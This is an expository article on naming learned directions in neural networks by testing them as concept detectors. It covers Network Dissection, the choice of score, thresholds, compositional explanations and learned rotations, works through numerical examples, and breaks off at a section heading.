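# Naming learned directions in a neural network by testing them as concept detectors

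## The procedure and its scores

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Many of its methods produce a set of directions, which are patterns across the network's internal numbers that seem to rise and fall with something in the input. A direction is a list of numbers and has no name. One common way to name it is to treat it as a yes-or-no classifier and measure how well it separates samples that contain a concept from samples that do not. The researcher repeats this for every concept on a list and names the direction after the concept with the best score. The idea goes back to Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017 to name single units in image classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to directions of any kind, in networks that process images, text and proteins.

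One concept on the list always scores best, even when none of them fits the direction. Whether the best-scoring concept describes the direction depends on the choice of score, the labels and the concepts on the list.

### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in numbers and outputs new ones, called its activations. If a layer outputs D numbers for a sample, those numbers form a vector, a point in a D-dimensional space called the layer's representation space.

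One input often yields many such vectors. An image classifier usually keeps a coarse grid of positions until late in the computation, and each position has a vector that roughly describes the patch of the image around it. A language model has one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and a protein model has one per amino-acid residue.

A direction is a vector w of length 1 in this space. The projection of a sample x onto it is the inner product w·x, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. With x = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. With w = (1, 0), it is 3, the first entry of x. A single neuron or channel, usually called a "unit", is therefore a direction along one coordinate axis.

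Directions matter because networks seem to store at least some concepts as directions, with a larger projection when the input contains more of the concept. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of this hypothesis, that some concepts have a direction, from a strong form, that all do. They count the success of simple linear classifiers as support for the weak form and cite work that refutes the strong form for some models.

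### Why a direction comes without a name

A researcher who trains a linear classifier on labelled pictures of cars knows in advance that the resulting direction is meant to detect cars. Other methods use no labels, so the directions they learn come without names. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation vector accurately as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of such methods in which people name the directions afterwards, by inspecting representative images or highlighted image regions and deciding what they have in common.

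Inspecting samples alone is a weak test of a direction's name. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the samples with the largest projections often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrary direction. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which text collection the examples came from. Scoring against labels at least takes into account the samples that do not fit a proposed name.

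A direction may also carry a concept for which people have no word. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might measure exactly when a pattern is active, and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what it distinguishes. Their formal argument shows only that there are more possible distinctions over an idealised internal state than finite descriptions. Whether trained networks use any of the distinctions that lack a description is an empirical question. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) raises a similar worry and concludes that people will need new words for machine concepts. On either view, a fixed list of human concepts can reveal only the part of a network that overlaps with the list.

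### The steps

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, define the procedure in section II.D of their paper under the name "basis labeling". A basis is here a set of directions that serve as new axes for the representation space. Each direction, together with a threshold, forms a linear classifier. The researcher evaluates how well it separates each concept's samples from those of other concepts, and names the direction on the strength of the results. A later paper, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, uses the term "direction labeling" for the same thing. With the safeguards that careful versions add, the steps are these:

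1. Choose a concept list and a probe dataset, a collection of samples with labels saying which concepts each one contains. Set part of it aside as a held-out split.
2. Run the samples through the network and compute the projection of each activation vector onto the direction.
3. Set a threshold b. The direction and the threshold together make a concept detector, which fires on a sample when w·x > b.
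4. For every concept on the list, compare the firings with that concept's positive samples (those that contain it) and negative samples (those that do not), and turn the comparison into a score.
5. Take the concept with the highest score as the provisional name.
6. Compute the score of that one concept again on the held-out split.
7. If the new score falls below a cut-off, leave the direction unnamed.

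Write C for the concept list, s for the score and D_label for the samples used in step 4. The name is then

$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\; s(w, b, c;\, D_{\text{label}})$$

and the number to report beside it is s(w, b, ĉ; D_held-out). Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give essentially this formula for neurons, and state that it also covers directions, sparse autoencoder features and trained linear classifiers. Their version leaves the score open, since most published naming methods differ mainly in what they put there.

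Step 6 is easy to skip, but without it the reported score tends to be too high, because the winner is the largest of many noisy scores. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore pick the name on the training split of their concept dataset and score it on the validation split. Their labels mark individual pixels, so they enlarge the detector's coarse map of firings to the size of the image and lay it over the labelled region. They add up the overlaps across the whole dataset before dividing, so an image with a large car counts more than one with a small car.

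Researchers have tried harder to eliminate the concept list in step 1 than any other part of the procedure. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods in which a language model receives the text on which a unit is most active and writes a free-form description of the unit. These descriptions aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary, but they need testing as much as listed concepts do. In the best-known early study, a second model predicted each neuron's activity from its description, and only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

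### The scores

For one detector and one concept, every sample falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) contain the concept and set off the detector. False positives (FP) set it off without containing the concept. False negatives (FN) contain the concept but do not set it off, and true negatives (TN) do neither. Six common scores depend only on the number of samples in each group.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
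|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of firings that contain the concept |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of the concept's positives on which the detector fires |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| IoU (intersection over union) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | samples with both firing and concept, divided by samples with either |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all samples on which detector and label agree |
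| Balanced accuracy | ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | mean of the detector's success rates on positives and on negatives |

F1 and IoU look like two opinions and are really one. Divide the top and bottom of the F1 formula by TP + FP + FN and the result is

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot IoU}{IoU + 1}$$

which rises whenever IoU rises. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give this derivation and conclude that the choice between the two cannot change a ranking. It does change the look of a cut-off, since an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of only 0.33.

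AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, works on the projections themselves. Take every pair of one positive and one negative sample, and count the share of pairs in which the positive has the higher projection, with a tie counting as half:

$$AUC = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \sum_{j \in \text{neg}} \left( \mathbf{1}[z_i > z_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[z_i = z_j] \right)$$

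Here z is a sample's projection, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. If two positives project to 2.6 and 1.9, and three negatives to 2.0, 0.4 and −1.0, the positive has the higher projection in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which compares classifiers trained on raw activations with classifiers trained on a few dictionary items, gives AUC's lack of a threshold as the reason for using it throughout. Applying the formula to the detector's yes-or-no outputs instead of its projections gives exactly the balanced accuracy.

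The definitions above treat the labels as the truth and the detector as the guess. Oikarinen and colleagues do the reverse for most of their paper, because they ask how well a description predicts a neuron's activity. Their "recall" is therefore what we call precision here, and vice versa. They call the balanced accuracy and AUC defined above "inverse balanced accuracy" and "inverse AUC".

### A worked example

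Suppose the probe dataset has 10,000 image patches, the detector fires on 500 of them, and there are three candidate concepts. "Car" has 600 positives, and the detector fires on 400 of them. "Wheel" has 150 positives, and the detector fires on 140. "Vehicle" has 1,500, and the detector fires on 480. The remaining counts follow by subtraction. For "car", FP = 500 − 400 = 100, FN = 600 − 400 = 200, and TN = 10,000 − 400 − 100 − 200 = 9,300.

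| | Car | Wheel | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 400 | 140 | 480 |
| FP | 100 | 360 | 20 |
| FN | 200 | 10 | 1,020 |
| TN | 9,300 | 9,490 | 8,480 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.80 | 140/500 = 0.28 | 480/500 = **0.96** |
| Recall | 400/600 = 0.67 | 140/150 = **0.93** | 480/1,500 = 0.32 |
| F1 | 800/1,100 = **0.73** | 280/650 = 0.43 | 960/2,000 = 0.48 |
| IoU | 400/700 = **0.57** | 140/510 = 0.27 | 480/1,520 = 0.32 |
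| Accuracy | 9,700/10,000 = **0.970** | 9,630/10,000 = 0.963 | 8,960/10,000 = 0.896 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½(0.667 + 0.989) = 0.83 | ½(0.933 + 0.963) = **0.95** | ½(0.320 + 0.998) = 0.66 |

So the same detector, tested on the same patches, gets the name "vehicle" under precision, "wheel" under recall and balanced accuracy, and "car" under IoU, F1 and accuracy.

Precision favors broad concepts. Almost anything that sets off a car detector is a vehicle, and the formula leaves out the 1,020 vehicles on which the detector does not fire. Recall favors narrow ones. Nearly every wheel is on something that sets off the detector, and the formula leaves out the 360 firings without a wheel. Balanced accuracy includes those 360 but divides them by 9,850 negatives, so they lower the final average for "wheel" by less than two points. IoU compares the true positives with both kinds of error and leaves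 out the true negatives. "Car" seems the most sensible of the three names, though not a very good one, since a fifth of the firings are not cars and a third of the cars go undetected.

Accuracy gives the same answer by a small margin, but it is a poor measure here because most of its value comes from the roughly nine thousand patches where the detector does not fire and the concept is absent. A detector that never fired would score 0.985 on "wheel", higher than the real one.

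The counts alone do not determine how the three concepts rank by AUC. Every positive that fires has a higher projection than every negative that does not, so the AUC is at least 0.90 for "wheel", 0.66 for "car" and 0.32 for "vehicle". All three could still be above 0.99, depending on how the projections are ordered on each side of the threshold.

The two conventions also define balanced accuracy differently. In the other convention, it is the average of precision and the share of silent patches that lack the concept. This gives 0.93 for "vehicle", 0.89 for "car" and 0.64 for "wheel". Two papers that both name directions by balanced accuracy could therefore give this direction different names.

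Oikarinen and colleagues, who tested 18 such scores systematically, begin with a smaller example of the same kind. A neuron fires on the two dogs and the cat in a set of six animal pictures. In the terms used here, "animal" and "pet" tie for the best precision, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" tie for the best recall. Of the three scores, only IoU is highest for "pet" alone.

### Where to put the threshold and the cut-off

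A detector consists of a direction and a threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this in terms of sets in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A direction needs a threshold to pick out any inputs. Together they pick out all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and a name has to match this set.

Changing the detector's threshold can change the direction's name. Suppose a lower threshold makes the detector in the example fire on 1,600 patches, 1,300 of them vehicles. The IoU for "vehicle" rises to 1,300/1,800 = 0.72. The IoU for "car" is at most 600/1,600 = 0.38, even if the detector fires on all 600 cars. The name therefore becomes "vehicle", although the direction itself has not changed.

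Researchers choose thresholds in several ways. Some methods learn a threshold along with each direction, as both papers by Doumanoglou do. Others fix the share of samples on which the detector may fire, such as the top 5 percent or the top 0.5 percent of projections. Still others try several thresholds and keep the best result, which adds another maximization to the search and makes the held-out score matter more.

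The cut-off in step 7 raises a similar problem, because the same score is easier to reach for a common concept than for a rare one. A detector that fires on every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's share of the samples, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In the example, that is 0.26 for "vehicle" and 0.03 for "wheel". An F1 of 0.3 would therefore be almost no evidence that a direction detects "vehicle", but good evidence that it detects "wheel".

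*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) describes a rule that counts a latent (one dictionary item of a sparse autoencoder) as a feature for a concept only if its F1 exceeds, by a fixed margin, a baseline based on the concept's prevalence. The rule is lenient in that the latent may pass at any one of five thresholds.

Whether a direction gets a name depends on the concept list as well as the direction, so a score below the cut-off does not show what went wrong. The right concept may be missing from the list, the threshold may be badly placed, the labels may have gaps, or the direction may respond to several unrelated things or to one coherent thing that has no word. Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activates a neuron as a concept in its own right, so that a neuron looks mixed only relative to the human vocabulary it is compared with.

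### Three questions that look alike

The scores can be arranged in a table with one row for each direction and one column for each concept. The procedure names a direction after the concept with the highest score in its row. To find which direction best detects a given concept, a researcher looks for the highest score in that concept's column. Testing whether any linear classifier can find the concept in the activations requires training a new classifier, called a linear probe, on labelled activations, because the best classifier may lie along a direction that is not in the table.

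Searching for the best concept for each direction can give different matches from searching for the best direction for each concept. Suppose direction A, the detector from the worked example, has an IoU of 0.57 on "car" and 0.27 on "wheel", while direction B scores 0.70 and 0.10. Both directions are named "car", but the best direction for "car" is B and the best for "wheel" is A. From the assigned names alone, the network would appear to have no wheel detector, whereas a search by concept would return A, though it detects wheels poorly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two searches need not agree and describe the many-to-many relation between neurons and concepts mathematically. In their illustration, three neurons cover "tiger", and one of them also covers "car".

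Yan and colleagues describe naming as roughly the inverse of machine learning. Naming searches for a concept that fits a fixed classifier, whereas training a probe searches for a classifier that fits a fixed concept. Training a probe in a 512-dimensional layer can adjust 512 weights and a threshold to fit the concept, but naming adjusts no parameters and only chooses a concept from the list.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the score of the best single latent can fall below that of a probe. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 2,048 latents on the activations of Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and looked for the latent that best detects each of several structural concepts. For helices, the best latent reached an F1 of 0.73, and a newly fitted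 probe on the raw activations reached 0.85. For strands, another basic shape that protein chains take, the scores were 0.51 and 0.82. A probe on all the latents together recovered about 97 percent of the raw probe's F1 across the structural concepts, so the latents kept most of the information, though no single latent held it all. The 0.51 is therefore not good evidence that the network represents strands poorly. The researchers also warn that picking the best of many latents can inflate scores for rare concepts, which is the same reason naming needs a held-out split.

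On a finite set of samples, a linear probe can separate a concept's positive samples from its negative ones without error only if the convex hull of the positives (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all) does not touch the convex hull of the negatives. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. If negative samples surround the positives, no linear probe can separate them perfectly, even when the network represents the concept clearly in some other form. A successful probe shows that the activations carry a signal correlated with the concept, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that it does not show that the network uses that signal.

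The same caution applies to a direction's name. The naming procedure tests w, the direction that reads the concept, and changing an activation along w need not be the right way to add the concept to it. The 2025 paper by Doumanoglou and colleagues explains why with a small model in which an activation vector is x = αs + βd. Here α is how strongly the concept is present, s is the direction along which the network writes it, and βd is unrelated variation. Projecting x onto w gives w·x = α(w·s) + β(w·d). To recover α cleanly, w has to be perpendicular to d and satisfy w·s = 1, and such a w will in general point in a different direction from s.

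Jedryszek and colleagues' strand direction detected strands in 97 held-out proteins with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it to the activations at the output of Boltz-1's main processing stage did not change the share of strand in the predicted structures. They suspect that the network stores strand pairing in a separate representation of residue pairs, which their edit could not affect. If so, "strand" correctly names what the direction detects, but changing the predicted strands would mean editing a different part of the network.

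## Single units in image classifiers

In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues asked raters to describe the image patches that most activated each unit of a scene classifier. Some units responded to particular objects, such as table lamps, although the network had learned only to tell scenes apart. Describing units by hand takes too long for networks with thousands of them, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the raters with a labelled dataset and a score. The score measured how well a unit outlined each concept in the dataset, and the paper named each unit after the concept it outlined best.

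### Broden and the firing threshold

The labels came from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), a probe dataset of some 60,000 images merged from five existing collections. Its 1,197 concepts include colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Labels for objects, parts and materials apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven color names. One pixel can have several labels: a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The number of images per concept is very uneven, averaging 38 for scenes and 59,250 for colors.

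A convolutional unit, the kind found in these classifiers, produces a coarse grid of activations for each image. For every unit k, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold T_k that its activations exceed at 0.5 percent of all positions in all images, or P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005. Every unit therefore fires about equally often, whatever it responds to. They then enlarged the grid to the size of the outlines by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid points with weighted averages, and let the unit fire wherever the enlarged map reached T_k. The score is the IoU with pixels as samples:

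$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels on which unit k fires in image x, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c. The sums leave out images with no labels from the concept's category, because a picture from the texture collection may show a car that nobody labelled.

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04. The method measures a layer's interpretability by counting the different concepts its units are named after.

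### What a score of 0.04 means

An IoU of 0.04 is very low when the concept is a small object. Suppose the concept covers 0.5 percent of the pixels and the unit also fires on 0.5 percent. At an IoU of 0.04, 7.7 percent of the firing area lies on the concept, and the unit covers 7.7 percent of the concept. Chance would give 0.5 percent. The unit and the concept are clearly associated, but more than nine tenths of the firing area lies outside the concept.

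For a concept that covers 10 percent of the pixels, an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to a precision of 81 percent. The unit still fires on only 0.5 percent of the pixels, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even if every firing pixel lies on the concept. If a concept covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels, no unit can pass the 0.04 cut-off. The cut-off is therefore lenient for small concepts and close to impossible to pass for large ones, and one cannot tell from the IoU alone which case applies.

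*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports precision and recall for the names that Network Dissection gives to units in the last layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The mean IoU was 0.05, mean precision was 14 percent and mean recall was 15 percent. On average, about 86 percent of the area where a unit fires therefore lies outside the concept it is named after.

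Bau and colleagues used the cut-off mainly to compare networks, and report that changing it does not alter the networks' ranking. This is a fair reason to trust the counts, but not the individual names. To check the names, they showed raters 15 highlighted patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For units that people could validly describe, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic names and 91 percent of the human descriptions in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent. The patches came from the images that activated each unit most, where a name is most likely to look right.

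A unit can also outline a concept badly and still detect well whether an image contains it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) updated the method by letting units fire on the top 1 percent of activations and taking labels from a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects). It kept the 4 percent cut-off. One unit was named "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, but its peak activation detected airplanes in ImageNet, a separate photo collection, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent.

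This result supports the name, but balanced accuracy can be high for a rare concept even when most of the images that activate the unit don't show it. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit were right 85.6 percent of the time on both airplane images and all other images, only about one in 85 of the images that activate it would show an airplane.

The 2020 study has stronger evidence from switching units off. Bau and colleagues looked for the four units whose removal most damaged the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. Removing all four cut accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The four units were named snow, mountain, house and tree. Since the researchers selected the units by the damage and not by their names, the match between the names and ski resorts is unlikely to be a coincidence.

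Other names depend heavily on the choice of probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, named 123 units of a scene classifier twice, using two of the collections inside Broden. Sixty units got very different names. Some of their examples, with the IoU in brackets:

| Unit | Name from Pascal | Name from ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
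| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washer (0.043) |
| 9 | potted plant (0.194) | plant (0.082) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |
| 446 | TV (0.086) | pool table (0.193) |

All of these scores pass the cut-off. A unit might respond to both pool tables and horses, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the name a unit got from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. They suspect this is because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images.

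The threshold also limits what a name covers, because a name chosen from the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations describes only those activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five ranges and named each range separately. One unit was named "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. They inspected 128 units and judged that about 15 percent responded to related concepts across all five ranges, though they call this judgment subjective.

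### Rotating the axes

A unit is only one direction among infinitely many, so naming single units in particular needs a reason. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this claim with their own score.

"Network Dissection" took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation Q to the representation space. Each coordinate of Qx is the projection of the activation vector x onto a random direction. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly by multiplying by the transpose of Q. The paper then named the 256 new directions in the same way as the units, and the number of different concepts found fell by 80 percent. Among partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number more.

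*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of concepts fell in both. It also retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations. The networks reached 51.7 and 51.9 percent accuracy, so the rotated activations were practically as useful for the task.

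The result makes sense if training has lined up some concepts with the axes. A random direction in 256 dimensions gives each unit a weight of around 1/16, so it would mix a good car unit with 255 others. The result also helps explain the earlier finding, which was based on the most active images. For the concept "head", Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction whose top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best unit's.

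The experiment compares units with random directions, so it doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would do better than units. One result is a hint that they might. A network trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, had far fewer named units but slightly higher accuracy than one trained without it. Bau and colleagues guess that batch normalization makes it easy for training to rotate the axes. If so, the network would still represent the concepts, but in directions that don't line up with single units.

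With random directions, 20 percent of the names above the cut-off remained, so passing the cut-off cannot by itself show that a direction is special to the network.

### Weighted combinations of units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) reversed the search, going by column as described earlier. For each concept in Broden, they looked for the unit (which they call a filter) that detects it best. They chose the filter on a training split and reported its IoU on a validation split, whereas Network Dissection used the same images for both.

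Their IoU also differs from the original in that it sums only over images that contain the concept. If a dog filter also fired on carpets, carpets in images without dogs would not lower its score. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those of Network Dissection, and they give little information about what else activates a filter.

The main experiment compared the best single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. The combined detector fires at a position when

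$$\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[A_k(x) > T_k] > 0$$

where A_k(x) is the activation of filter k and T_k is its usual threshold. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights w_k from the labelled outlines. The inputs are yes-or-no firings, so w is a direction in the space of firings and not quite a direction in the representation space. In a second task, deciding whether an image contains the concept anywhere, they used the average activations themselves.

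On the outlining task, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 91.6 percent of concepts in the first layer of AlexNet and 75.7 percent in the fifth. For whole images, the share was between 85 and 90 percent in every layer. Combinations scored two to four times as high as single filters in networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times as high in networks trained without human labels. Scores for colors improved by up to a factor of four, even though one filter might seem enough to detect a color.

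Outlining most concepts did not require the whole layer. In the fifth layer, outlining worked best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects, and 128 for colors. When a combination of filters did worse than a single filter, the concept usually either had between 10 and 100 training images, so the weights overfitted, or was an object that filled less than 1 percent of the image.

So "dog" can be the best available name for a unit that accounts for only a small part of what the layer encodes about dogs. A single filter can also respond to several concepts. One in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so "sheep" would be a poor name for it.

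### Names made of several concepts

A unit like that might be easier to describe with a formula such as "sheep OR horse OR cow". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to names of this kind, which combine Broden concepts using AND, OR and NOT. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion formulas of length three, far too many to test them all. They instead use a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends each by one concept to form candidates for the next.

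Network Dissection labels unit 106 of ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and a formula of ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court but excludes football fields and railings, so "sports field" describes the unit better than "bullring". Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, a gain of 68 percent.

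Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 units and judged that 69 percent of the units expressed a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 percent fired for at least some unrelated things. One meaningful formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they recognized as a detector of vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the formula combined concepts it does label, and a person had to see what the three had in common.

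Some gain in IoU is guaranteed, or nearly so, because a search over formulas of up to ten concepts includes all the single ones. The arithmetic of OR makes it easy to gain more. Suppose adding a concept to the formula brings in a firing pixels that the formula had missed and b pixels on which the unit does not fire. The intersection grows by a and the union by b, so the IoU rises whenever

$$\frac{a}{b} > IoU$$

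When the IoU is 0.05, adding a concept raises it if the unit fires on at least 5 percent of the newly covered pixels. For example, suppose the intersection is 100 pixels and the union is 2,000. If an added concept covers 500 new pixels and the unit fires on 50 of them, the IoU rises from 0.05 to 150/2,450 = 0.061, even though the unit fires on only a tenth of the added pixels. An unrelated concept would not raise the IoU, because a unit fires on only 0.5 percent of pixels overall, but a weakly related one would. The lower the initial IoU, the weaker the relation can be.

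Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared three-concept formulas with single concepts using a detection score, the share of images containing the named thing in which the unit fires on it. In all four networks they tried, the formula had a higher IoU than the single concept for at least 99.8 percent of units, but a higher detection score for only 43 to 61 percent. As formulas grew to ten concepts, the IoU kept rising while the detection score generally fell. Much of the advantage of long names therefore comes from the choice of score, though this does not prove the short names right, because the detection score is a kind of recall and favors narrow names.

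The precision figures support the same conclusion. When La Rosa and colleagues went from one concept to three, the mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the mean precision rose only from 14 to 15 percent. They also ran their search on untrained networks and got formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which they call default labels. In the trained ResNet-18, default labels dominated the lowest range of activations, where the mean IoU was 0.27, far higher than in any other range. In that range, the firings and the colors both cover so much of the images that they overlap heavily whatever the unit does.

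Longer names also contain clauses that the dataset has no examples to test. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the example "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This name implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has none, so "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" gets exactly the same IoU. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length, and they used it to show that beam search had missed the best one for 9 percent of units in ResNet-18 and 39 percent in DenseNet-161. The better formulas mostly contained different concepts but raised the mean IoU of the affected units by only 0.002 to 0.004, so quite different names can fit a unit almost equally well.

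More recent work tries to rely less on outlines drawn by people. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to draw the masks and lets the user add or remove concepts after seeing the first results. This makes it easier to supply a missing concept, but longer explanations still get higher scores in the search.

A formula is more convincing when it predicts how the network behaves on images that weren't used to find it. Mu and Andreas named one unit "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and it contributed strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they colored the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's prediction changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake. According to its formula, another unit, which contributed to "clean room", also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed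 the prediction to "clean room", but only in the network that the formula came from.

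## Directions learned without labels

A random rotation of a layer's axes removes most of the names its units had, but a carefully chosen rotation might produce directions that match concepts better than the units do. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched for such a rotation using only the layer's activations, then used labels to name and score the directions. A 2025 study by Doumanoglou and colleagues allowed any angle between the directions and reported much more complete numerical results.

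### Learning a rotation

A patch of a red car may set off detectors for "car" and "red", but it should not set off "plane", "sky" or "white". If every concept had a perfect detector, each patch would set off only a few of them. The 2023 method reverses this reasoning by searching for a set of detectors of which each patch sets off only a few, in the hope that they detect concepts. They may not, because a detector can fire rarely and still respond to nothing a person would recognize. The directions therefore need a naming test as much as single units do.

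The search starts from the coordinate axes and turns them, keeping all directions perpendicular and of length 1. For each direction, the method shifts and rescales the projections so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. Write z for the rescaled projection of patch p onto direction i. The detector's confidence is

$$y_{p,i} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_{p,i} - b}{M}\right)$$

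where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The detector fires when y exceeds 0.5, which happens when z exceeds the threshold b. Because the projections share a common scale, one learned b and one learned M serve all the detectors.

A sparsity loss measures how widely a patch's confidence spreads over the detectors. It divides each confidence by the patch's total and takes the entropy of the resulting shares, averaged over patches:

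$$\mathcal{L}^{s} = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[-\sum_i q_{p,i}\log_2 q_{p,i}\Big], \qquad q_{p,i} = \frac{y_{p,i}}{\sum_j y_{p,j}}$$

With three detectors and confidences of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.57. If all three are equally confident, it is 1.58. But confidences of 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 also give 0.57, although no detector fires, because only the shares count. Three more losses rule out this and other useless solutions:

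- The maximum activation loss is small only if the detectors with the largest shares are also confident in absolute terms. In the example, dividing all confidences by ten raises it from 0.57 to 3.89.
- The inactive classifier loss penalizes a detector that fires on too few patches. Without it, one detector could take every patch and the rest could stay silent. In a typical setting with 512 detectors, the penalty begins below about 0.14 percent of patches.
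- The maximum margin loss is 1/M, so it favors a large M. A large M makes the sigmoid shallow, and the detectors can then be confident only if most projections lie far from the threshold.

When Doumanoglou and colleagues removed the inactive classifier loss, the learned directions scored clearly worse than the natural axes (the single units) on one of their two measures, in both networks they tried.

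Perpendicular directions suit some concepts better than others. If "car" and "red" are independent, their detectors should be perpendicular, or a car would count as slightly red. The 2023 study notes that this argument fails for concepts that occur together, such as a car and its wheels. It also reports that directions trained with labels meet at 86 degrees on average in one network and 88 in another. These averages are weak support for perpendicular directions, since random directions in a 512-dimensional space also meet at close to 90 degrees. The smallest angle, 45.5 degrees, is more informative because no rotation of perpendicular axes can produce two directions that close together.

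### Learned thresholds

Doumanoglou and colleagues named the directions using IoU on the Broden dataset, with separate splits for naming and scoring, but replaced Network Dissection's quantile thresholds with the learned threshold. When the rescaling is undone, each direction's threshold is the same number of standard deviations above its mean projection. Detectors can therefore fire at different rates, depending on how their projections are distributed, whereas the quantile rule gives every unit the same low rate.

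The natural axes kept their quantile thresholds in the comparison, so a higher IoU for the learned detectors could come from better directions, better-placed thresholds, or both.

### Two ways to add up the scores

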